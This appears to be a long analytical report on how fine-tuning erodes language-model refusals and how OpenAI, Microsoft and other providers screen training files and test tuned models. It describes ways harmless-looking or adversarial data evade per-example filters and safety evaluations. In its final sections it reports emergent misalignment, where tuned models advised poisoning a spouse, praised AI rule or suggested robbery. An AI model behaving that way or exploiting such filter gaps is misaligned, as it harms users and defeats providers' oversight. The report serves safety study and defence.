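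Harmless data can shift the opening of a refusal because its answers often begin with tokens the aligned model gives low probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token of the desired answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and usually causes a much larger update. Aligned chat models give very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a customer's examples often go straight to the answer, for instance a database query, so their first tokens have the highest loss. Qi and colleagues measured the updates during training on harmless data and found them much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

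They suggest that these large early updates also affect the openings of refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SQL Create Context, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and on Samsum, a dataset of conversations with summaries. The harmfulness rate started at 1.5%. After ten updates of 64 examples each, it was 13.6% with the database queries and 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 updates, it was 14.9% and 25.5%. Nearly all of the increase came in the first ten updates, while the model was still learning to leave out pleasantries, which is consistent with their suggestion.

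The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and others describe the damage differently. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts an internal mechanism that routes harmful prompts to a refusal. The two accounts may well be compatible, since one describes the model's output and the other describes the computation that selects it.

### Remedies that change the training

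If shallow alignment is the problem, a provider could deepen the alignment before customers train the model or protect the opening words of its responses during that training. Qi and colleagues tested both on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To deepen the alignment, the researchers trained the model further on 256 harmful instructions with refusals. Half of the refusals came at once, and the other half came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. They mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's answers to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, the model differed from the pretrained one much further into a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time and the deepened model 2.8%. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate against text-davinci-003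 dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on preferences in stages. It reports that this suppresses the text between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training does. The measurement is of the aligned model itself, so it doesn't show how much of the suppression would survive a customer's fine-tuning job.

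The second remedy changes the customer's own training job. It multiplies the update for each token by a weight,

w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β),

where p is the probability that the model being trained now gives the customer's token and q is the probability that the original aligned model gave it. At the start p equals q, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As p rises above q the weight shrinks, and β determines how fast. Suppose a token has become ten times as likely as it was. With β = 2 the weight is about 0.02, which all but stops further change, and with β = 0.1 it is still about 0.89. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after that. They also began with a warm-up, which means that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates.

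Their results below are harmfulness rates after training on three harmless datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's rate before training was 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with warm-up | Protected opening, with warm-up | Ordinary, from the deepened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
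| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Both remedies worked, but the third column deserves more attention than the paper gives it. For harmless data, warm-up alone did almost as well as the new training objective. Without warm-up, the new objective did not help on the summaries, where the rate stayed at 23.1%. Warm-up is a routine setting that adds no expense, and it left performance on the customer's task unchanged. Its success also supports the explanation above, because smaller early updates should help if large ones do the harm. The paper emphasizes the new objective more because it also gave strong protection against deliberately harmful data, where warm-up alone mostly failed.

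Protecting the first few tokens reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems from 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 37.4%, while scores on the other two tasks fell by less than two points. Applying the strong setting to every token kept the model safe but left its accuracy at 2.1%, so it had learned almost nothing.

The same ordinary fine-tuning did little damage to an aligned Gemma model with 7 billion weights, which went from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. This may be partly because the researchers used a learning rate for Gemma that was a quarter of the one they used for Llama.

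A company that runs a hosted service can do all of this because it controls the training code. A customer who uploads a file usually cannot tell whether the provider uses warm-up or protects the opening of an answer, and cannot add such protection if it doesn't.

### Mixing safety examples into the customer's file

A natural remedy is for the provider to add harmful requests paired with refusals to every customer's training file, so that the model is trained to refuse while it learns the customer's task. The account of shallow alignment gives some reason to expect this to work, because each such example makes the refusal's opening words more likely again.

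In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset with different numbers of safety examples mixed in. With no safety examples, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. It was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so the best result removed a little less than half of the increase. Mixing in safety examples also helped a great deal when the training data were deliberately harmful, but the model still ended up less safe than it was before training.

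Going from 500 to 1,000 safety examples brought no improvement. The two results differ by about eight of the 330 test instructions, which could easily be chance, but an effect that grew steadily with the number of examples should have shown up. The paper's explanation is that the original model acquired its refusals through RLHF, while the added examples only gave it refusals to imitate. The safety examples' small share of the training data may also matter. Alpaca has roughly 50,000 examples, so even 1,000 safety examples made up only about 2% of the total.

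The 2023 experiment tested only one model, so it does not show that mixing cannot work. The deepened Llama model in the 2024 paper was also trained on extra safety examples, and it held up well under later training on harmless data. But those examples taught the model to recover from a harmful start, and it was trained on them before the customer's data. The 2023 experiment does rule out the simpler claim that adding a few hundred ordinary refusals to the file restores the model's original refusal behavior.

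Mixing in examples of refusals may also make the model refuse harmless requests, which matters to a hospital or to a company that trains a model to detect hate speech. The 2023 paper left the trade-off between safety and usefulness for others to study.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The models in these experiments are old, and companies have changed their alignment training since. The most careful recent measurement is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council. They fine-tuned the aligned versions of two Llama 3 models (1 and 8 billion weights) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion) on Alpaca and on four datasets whose answers a program can check, including GSM8K. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, for a total of 80 runs of five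 passes each. After every pass, they asked the model 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first and second passes, then fell. After the fifth pass, both models with 8 billion weights were about as harmful as before training, and the 4-billion Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model ended up worse on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate when trained on Alpaca had also peaked after one pass, but it was still far above its starting level after five.

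Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last pass, so a customer who trains for five passes and keeps the final version would get a model that has largely recovered. A customer who stops after a pass or two to save money, or who picks an early checkpoint, may get the model near its worst.

Part of the apparent harm also came from the measurement. Two of the datasets teach the model to answer with a single letter or with yes or no. After training on them, the Qwen models often answered dangerous questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe even though they gave no useful help. On Alpaca, where the answers made sense, a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals still led to different conclusions about the same models, and this disagreement was separate from the variation between repeated tests.

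Other papers still find clear damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA and reports a substantial loss of safety in both, though smaller than with harmful data. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian results, in which the same Llama model was roughly back at its starting level after five passes through the same kind of problems. Differences in settings, length of training and judge could explain the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a remedy, which looks more impressive next to a badly damaged baseline. Vishnubhotla and colleagues complain that papers of this kind choose their training settings almost arbitrarily, and they recommend using whatever settings work best for the customer's task.

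The effect persists in models like those of the current generation, but it is less regular than the 2023 results suggested, and in some runs it is temporary. These results show that ordinary training can still change how often a model refuses, sometimes by a lot. But the models tested are all small and open-weight, so they are a poor guide to how far refusals would fall in a large closed model such as GPT-4.1, where the provider's training method is also unknown.

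### Is a hosted model as risky as an open-weight one?

In January 2024, governments were considering limits on the release of open-weight models, partly because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. That month, several of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments replied in a Stanford policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), that a closed model has the same weakness if customers can fine-tune it. They had removed the safeguards of a closed and an open-weight model with equally little data and money, and no known defence could guarantee to prevent this. They concluded that policymakers should worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it.

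The brief variously says that fine-tuning access brings closed models "closer to" open ones in risk, that the two are "similar", and that they carry "the same risks". The experiments support the first and weakest claim well. They show that keeping the weights secret did not keep the refusals in place in 2023, which refutes any argument for closed models that rested on that ground alone.

The stronger versions need more than this, because the risk from a model also depends on what happens after its refusals are gone. An open-weight model then has no other safeguard. The user can train it as often as necessary on a private machine, where nobody else sees the data or the prompts, and Meta cannot recall downloaded copies. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can intervene at every stage from the training file to the use-time filter, close the customer's account, and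 switch the model off.

A failed attempt on a hosted service may also alert the provider, while someone using an open-weight model can try again without that risk.

Henderson and colleagues concede that closed models may be easier to defend in the future, but warn that customers may lose privacy if the company inspects all their data. They argue that providers' controls were not yet having much effect, and the evidence from 2023 supports them. OpenAI's data filter did not stop the researchers' fine-tuning jobs, and its public classifier flagged hardly any of the harmful answers that resulted from training on Alpaca.

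The comparison also depends on capability. The brief compares how easily someone can remove the refusals, but contains little about what the model can do without them. If the best closed models are more capable than the best open-weight ones, a closed model without refusals could be the more dangerous of the two, and the provider's remaining controls would have to make up for that. The brief could have given this point against closed models more weight.

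Keeping the weights secret has a different drawback for customers who mean no harm. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customises a model for schoolchildren without realising that the training also weakened its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the company could try to repair the damage itself, using a method such as SafeLoRA, which the Canadian researchers also examined. SafeLoRA compares the pretrained and aligned weights to find what alignment changed, then adjusts the customer's adapter to interfere less with those changes. A customer of a hosted service has neither set of weights and depends on the provider to do this. The brief recommends that providers at least tell customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and that they share the tools needed to restore them.

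A closed model that customers can fine-tune is about as risky as an open-weight model of the same ability if the provider's checks on the training data, the fine-tuned model and its use do little. The better those checks work, the safer the closed model is. As of January 2024, OpenAI had published almost nothing that would let an outsider judge how well its checks worked.

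## 2024 to 2026: how providers screen data and test the finished model

OpenAI's 2023 data filter checked customers' files for harmful content, so it could not catch files without harmful content that still weakened the model's refusals. A test of the fine-tuned model can detect weakened refusals whatever caused them, because it measures the model's behavior directly. Microsoft announced such a test on 21 May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning in public preview after six months of private trials.

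AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for the test in a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. Customers feared that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier while learning something new, would remove the mechanisms that limit harmful output. Microsoft also wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting a powerful model for harmful ends.

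The worry about losing those mechanisms is also evidence that Microsoft's customers train the aligned GPT-4. Microsoft's transparency note for the OpenAI models it hosts supports this too, since it says that the "GPT-4 base model" went through RLHF.

OpenAI also tests finished models, but it has not said when it started. Its fine-tuning guide has a passage about this testing that links to the May 2024 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, so OpenAI probably wrote the passage after that edition appeared.

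### OpenAI's check of the training file

OpenAI's guide does not describe the data filter. The best available evidence is the rejection message, which a customer copied into *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, a file is rejected either because it contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it is an attempt to produce a model whose answers would violate them.

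The phrase "too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples. One in a file of a thousand presumably does not stop a job, but OpenAI has not published the number or share that does. The other ground is broader and could cover a file whose examples look acceptable one by one but together train the model to give bad answers. OpenAI has not said whether it runs a separate check for this. The message does not list any lines or categories, so the customer cannot tell which ground applied.

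OpenAI's filter seems to involve more than the public Moderation API. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that no example in their file scored above 0.001 on the API's current model. OpenAI still rejected the file for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. If the account is accurate, OpenAI screens files for its newer models more strictly, or differently. One customer's description of an unpublished file is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the 2023 design, which used a GPT-4 judge alongside the classifier.

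### The 13 categories

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, which fall into six groups.

| Subject | OpenAI's names for the categories |
|---|---|
| Attacks on people or groups | hate, hate/threatening, harassment/threatening |
| Violence | violence |
| Self-harm | self-harm/instructions, self-harm/intent |
| Sexual content | sexual, sexual/minors |
| Help with forbidden acts or causes | illicit, advice, propaganda |
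| Sensitive data | sensitive, highly-sensitive |

The eight categories in the first four rows closely resemble the labels of OpenAI's 2022 classifier. The "illicit" category covers advice on non-violent crimes such as shoplifting, an important omission from the 2022 labels. It should also cover most malware and fraud, two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaker areas after training on harmless data in 2023.

Four of the definitions give little detail. OpenAI defines "advice" as "Advice or guidance that violates our policies", and "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" in the same way. A customer who trains a model to answer medical or legal questions cannot tell from these definitions which answers would fail.

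None of the definitions mentions honesty. None of the 13 categories clearly covers a fine-tuned model that invents facts, flatters users who are wrong, ranks job applicants by ethnicity or leaves security holes in the code it writes. Ordinary insults are missing too. OpenAI notes that hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment, but the test's only harassment category requires violence or serious harm. The list covers only what a model writes, so it omits actions such as deleting files without permission while operating software. It also has no category for refusing harmless requests.

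The vaguer categories may cover some of these cases. OpenAI itself advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

Two of the definitions fit a user's request better than a model's answer. OpenAI's example of illicit content is "how to shoplift", and "self-harm/intent" covers a speaker who says they plan to hurt themselves, which a chatbot would rarely say. OpenAI may therefore use the categories to sort its test prompts and then check how the model responds to each one.

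### How a pass threshold works

OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and blocks the model from deployment if too many of the tested examples in any one category fail. It does not publish the thresholds, the number of examples or how it judges them. All three affect how often a harmless model fails, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose OpenAI sends 100 prompts in each category and allows up to five failures. A customer's model gives an unacceptable answer 3% of the time in every category, which is below the limit. By chance, it will sometimes exceed the limit anyway. The probability of more than five failures in one category is

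1 − Σ C(100, k) · 0.03^k · 0.97^(100−k) ≈ 0.08,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 5 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. The model must pass all 13 categories. If the results are independent, it does so with probability 0.92^13, or about one in three. OpenAI would block it in roughly two out of three attempts.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have less than a 1% chance of being blocked. But the judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails 2% of the good answers, the model's apparent failure rate rises from 1% to about 3%, and the chance of a block rises to two in three. OpenAI may use much larger samples or more generous limits than this example assumes. Still, because failing any one of the 13 categories blocks the model, even a small error rate in the judge can cause many false rejections.

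A model whose failure rate had risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, would still pass this imaginary test more than 99 times in 100. OpenAI's documentation describes fixed thresholds and doesn't mention a comparison with the starting model, so a fine-tuned model can meet OpenAI's standard and still refuse less reliably than it did before.

When a model fails, OpenAI adds a message to the job listing the categories it failed. The customer can also retrieve the job's `moderation_checks` events through the API, which give the results by category and any enforcement action. OpenAI suggests using this information to decide which categories need more training data, and points to the Model Spec for rules and examples.

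Under that advice, the customer has to make the repair, and it may not be enough. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding refusals to an ordinary training file undid less than half of the damage. A second attempt may also get a different result for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed even though an earlier model trained on the same dataset had passed. A reply attributes this to a problem that OpenAI had since fixed.

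### The check named refusals_v3

The test's name appears in OpenAI's job logs but not in its guide. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a forum thread from 12 February 2026, contains the log of a job that trained GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for 47 minutes and saved two checkpoints. It then created the finished model and began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies within the same second.

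Eleven minutes later, according to the log, a "moderation eval" called refusals_v3 hit an internal error and OpenAI tried again. It made a third attempt after another 30 minutes, and then the job failed. Other customers in the thread reported the same fault with unrelated, harmless data, and one said it had started within the past day. The job therefore failed because of an outage, not because the model broke the rules.

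The name refusals_v3 suggests that the test checks for refusals and that OpenAI has revised it at least twice. It was in use by 2025, when customers in the thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* quoted errors that occurred while refusals_v3 was running for the category "hate". They also mentioned "illicit" and "sexual". All three names appear in OpenAI's list of 13 categories, so refusals_v3 is very probably the documented test or a large part of it.

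OpenAI has not published what counts as failing the test. If the test counts refusals, it may give the wrong result for models that answer dangerous questions with a single useless letter, as some did in the Canadian experiments, or that decline only the dangerous part of a request.

The logs also leave it unclear which versions of the model OpenAI tests. The February log shows one evaluation, after both checkpoints existed. The error messages from 2025 refer to a "snapshot", which could mean the finished model or a checkpoint. This matters because, in the Canadian experiments, early checkpoints were often less safe than the final version.

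The February fault, which OpenAI had not publicly explained, returned in May 2026. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer describes three failed jobs with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini and asks whether the model, which is finished before the test runs, can be used at that point.

In both months, a job failed when OpenAI could not complete the test, even though nobody had found anything wrong with the model. This is the cautious choice, since accepting models during an outage would leave some of them untested. But customers lose the result of a completed training run because of a fault they cannot fix.

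The May log also shows that OpenAI validated that training file within a single second, although the number of training steps implies that it held at least 151 examples. A language model could hardly have judged the content of all of them in that time. Either OpenAI checks the content at another point, perhaps during the upload, or this step checks only the format.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft documents its process more fully. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic filter checks the customer's data before training for four harm types: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a specified severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the harm types.

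Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails this check, or for a training run whose finished model fails the later test. GPT-4 training cost $102 an hour in May 2024, so this could save customers a lot of money.

Microsoft's limit is based on how severe the content is, while OpenAI's rejection message refers to the number of examples that break the rules. A severity limit could accept a file full of mildly hostile text that a limit on the number of violations would stop, and it could reject a large file because of a few extreme lines. Microsoft does not publish the severity level or say whether one line is enough to fail a file.

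The message can be more specific than Microsoft's sample. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes one that includes "violence (70)", apparently the number of flagged lines, and lists some of their line numbers. The filter had flagged a validation file, which a service uses to measure progress rather than to update the weights, so Microsoft screens validation files too.

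After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same four types. If the rate is above an acceptable level, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which types were responsible. Microsoft says it uses the same approach to test the original models.

The test uses the general safety metrics of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft explains elsewhere that in its safety evaluations, a specially fine-tuned GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts for the application under test, and another GPT-4o model labels the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The test of fine-tuned models probably works similarly. The result would then depend on which labels count as harmful and how many harmful answers Microsoft accepts, but Microsoft hasn't published either.

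Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check. Ayala's organisation had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models, but this did not lift the check on its training data. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace in the same region as the customer's service. It does not store training data in connection with the evaluation, and records only whether the model is deployable.

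Storing only the verdict protects the customer's data, but a customer whose model passes does not find out whether it passed easily or narrowly. Neither the customer nor an auditor can go back to the simulated conversations to check whether the judge was right.

The page that describes all these steps names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it predates the newer models on Azure. Microsoft's later documents still describe the main features. The transparency note, which mentions models as recent as GPT-5.4, says that Microsoft evaluates both the training data and the model's outputs against fixed thresholds. A data privacy page last revised in October 2025 says that Microsoft logs only the verdict. Neither document's passage on fine-tuning lists the harm types or describes the simulated conversations, so Microsoft may have changed those details.

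The 2024 announcement emphasised that a fine-tuned model may stop refusing harmful requests, but the transparency note omits this risk. The note does warn that a model may pick up stereotypes, lose general abilities, repeat private text from its training data or become harder to explain.

Microsoft's four harm types are also narrower than OpenAI's 13 categories. They do not explicitly include instructions for crime, so a fine-tuned model that writes malware or fraudulent letters might pass. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own systems and runs its service separately, so a customer who trains GPT-4o mini on the same file at both companies could get a usable model from one and a rejection from the other.

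Microsoft's 2024 announcement also states that customers can deploy the last three checkpoints of each job. It says the test covers "the resulting model" but does not say whether Microsoft tests each checkpoint before a customer deploys it.

### What Google, Amazon and Anthropic disclose

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to choose a Gemini model, upload a file and set the adapter size. It doesn't mention a filter for harmful training data or a safety test of the tuned model.

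Google's guide describes an optional evaluation after training, but the customer chooses what it measures. In Google's example, a judge scores the fluency of each answer from 0 to 1. A customer could write a safety metric instead, but the guide does not require one or set a score that the model must reach before it can be used. Google may run safety checks that it describes elsewhere or not at all, so a customer who reads only this guide would not know to expect a rejection.

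Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Responsible use*, which covers the first version of Amazon's Nova models, lists the content that Amazon tries to moderate when it develops them, including violence, malware, misinformation and child abuse. The list describes work on the starting model, not the screening of a customer's training file. Amazon says it shares responsibility for safety with customers and tells them to evaluate the outputs for their own use.

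AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* lists errors caused by missing permissions, the wrong region, badly formatted files and images of the wrong size, but no rejection for harmful content. This is a little more evidence that Amazon does not often reject files for harmful content, since a troubleshooting guide would probably mention a frequent error. The guide may cover only common errors, however, so it does not show that Amazon has no filter.

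Anthropic made the strongest claim about the safety of fine-tuned models. In July 2024, it let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, its fastest and cheapest model at the time, through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) states that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs", which implies that customers started from an aligned model.

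Anthropic's claim concerns the training process itself, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says that it protects refusals at that stage. The claim is plausible, because researchers reduced the damage to Llama's refusals that year by starting training more gently and by limiting how far the first few words of an answer could change. But Anthropic does not describe its technique, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles either of these.

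The announcement includes no safety measurements. It reports that fine-tuning raised Haiku's accuracy at classifying online comments from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens per query by 85%. It also includes a result from SK Telecom, which had earlier trained GPT-4 with OpenAI and reported 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses. To support the safety claim, Anthropic would have needed to show how often Haiku complied with harmful requests before and after training on several ordinary datasets.

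A simple data filter could block Anthropic's own example, since a file that trains a model to recognise insults, threats and explicit content presumably contains many of them. Ayala ran into this problem at Microsoft, where the flagged violent examples were essential to a classifier. Anthropic says that customers' data stayed within their own AWS environment, but does not say whether their files had to pass any filter.

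### Filters that remain when the model is in use

Microsoft applies the same kind of real-time filter to base and fine-tuned models, checking prompts and answers against configured thresholds. Customers with permission can adjust this filter, but not the checks during training. Microsoft also looks for patterns of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by employees.

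OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Safety checks* describes a system that classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. It can also delay a streamed answer until an extra check is complete, or block an individual user. OpenAI says it may currently restrict users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

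This description does not cover the models that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning, because they all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on "all fine-tuned models", but the link it gives leads to the post-training test.

In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the guides and announcements named above do not show whether the company has the safeguard.

| Provider | Data filter | Post-training test | Who sets the thresholds | What the customer learns | Use-time filter on a tuned model |
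|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; method undisclosed | Yes, in 13 categories | OpenAI; values undisclosed | For a file, only a general reason; for a model, results by category | Undisclosed; described only for GPT-5 and later |
| Microsoft | Yes, for four harm types | Yes, with simulated conversations | Microsoft; values undisclosed | Harm types; for a file, sometimes a count and line numbers | Yes; adjustable with permission |
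| Google (Gemini) | Undisclosed | Safety test undisclosed; optional test with the customer's own metrics | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for safety | Undisclosed |
| Amazon (Nova) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for tuned models |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Providers have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because someone who wanted a harmful model could aim just below a published limit. They could still publish how often their checks reject harmless jobs and miss harmful ones without revealing the thresholds, but none of these documents contains such figures. Outside researchers have begun to measure the checks, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that some deliberate attempts to remove safeguards evade both content moderation of the dataset and safety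 evaluations of the model.

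## 2025: harmful change from data in which no example looks harmful

OpenAI and Microsoft filter customers' training examples for harmful content. In 2025, researchers found that a model can change for the worse after training on files with none of the content these filters check for. Some files held ordinary-looking computer code or advice, and others held only numbers. A provider can fix part of this by checking for more kinds of content, but the rest of the problem comes from judging examples one at a time.

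### The limit of a per-example filter

Call the customer's file D, and let it consist of n examples z₁ to zₙ, each a prompt with the desired answer. A per-example filter gives each example a harm score s(z) and accepts the file if

s(zᵢ) < τ for every i from 1 to n,

where τ is a threshold that the provider sets. Training then turns the starting model M into a new model

M_D = T(M, D),

where T stands for the training procedure. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) uses similar notation but describes a looser rule, under which providers reject a file only if a classifier flags too much of it. A file with no flagged examples passes under either rule, so the same limit applies to both.

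Whether M_D will behave acceptably depends on the whole file and on M, but the filter checks only each example's score. It passes any file whose examples all score below τ, whatever the combination and whichever model the customer trains. If one such combination does damage, the provider can block it only by making at least one of its examples fail. That example will then fail in every other customer's file too, even where it does no harm.

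Suppose a travel agency trains a model on 1,000 replies to its customers. Whenever a train and a plane would both do, the reply recommends the train. Each reply is sound advice, and none states that trains are better, but the trained model will probably recommend trains to everyone. Someone could see the preference only by comparing many replies.

Small pushes like this add up because training combines the adjustments from all the examples. As a simplified illustration, suppose each reply pushes the model 1 unit toward trains and 10 units up or down, at random, on something unrelated, such as sentence length. Over the file's 1,000 replies, the pushes toward trains add up to 1,000 units, while the random ones mostly cancel, typically leaving about 10 · √1000 ≈ 316.

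Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind by researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit. They trained models such as GPT-4o on choices between gambles, in which people preferred, for example, a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so no single choice is unreasonable, and the data did not contain words like "risk". The trained model became more prone to take risks. When the researchers asked it to describe how it made decisions, its answers included "bold" and "risk-seeking".

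*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), by Davies and colleagues, finds that checking each training example separately also has basic limits as a defence against deliberate misuse.

### Emergent misalignment

The Truthful AI group then experimented with insecure code, which leaves a program open to hackers. Jan Betley and colleagues assembled 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. They trained several models on these pairs, including GPT-4o, a closed model that outsiders can train only through a hosted service.

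The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to poison him. The researchers called this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general, emergent misalignment.

How often this happened depends on the questions. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 20% on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers picked the eight questions in the selection afterwards for their interesting results, but fixed the larger set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the fairer estimate.

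The model still refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. But the code-trained models gave malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?" much more often than models the researchers had trained to stop refusing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes this change from a loss of refusals. A test that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the experiments of 2023 and 2024 did, can therefore miss this change.

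Betley and colleagues trained models on two more files to find out whether the code itself was responsible. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the files.

| Training file | What the user asks for | What the assistant gives | Broad misalignment on the standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
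| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The insecure and educational files contain the same answers, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that intent explains it. Someone who slips a security hole into another person's program probably means harm, while someone who supplies one to a teacher on request does not.

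This explanation is incomplete. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like those examples. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code hardly ever gave such answers.

A better per-example filter could catch much of this data. A judge that checks code for security holes could find one in a single example. Because it assesses the request together with the answer, it could still accept the educational file. For insecure code, the main gap is therefore in the categories that providers check. But the damage also depended on the starting model, which a score for a single example cannot reflect. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when a user asked for code.

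### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects made it misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

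A judge can recognise a subtle error about brakes only if it knows enough about brakes. The paper warns that incorrect data that otherwise look innocuous may get past safeguards that screen for malicious data.

Whether a bad answer does measurable damage can also depend on the rest of the file. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, 25% wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the file.

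Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by training OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A filter that checks only example answers would find nothing, so the provider would also need to check the customer's grader.

One of their experiments used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has for internal evaluations and never trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one, so refusal training in the starting model neither prevented the change nor caused it. Nothing in the paper suggests that customers' jobs start from the helpful-only version.

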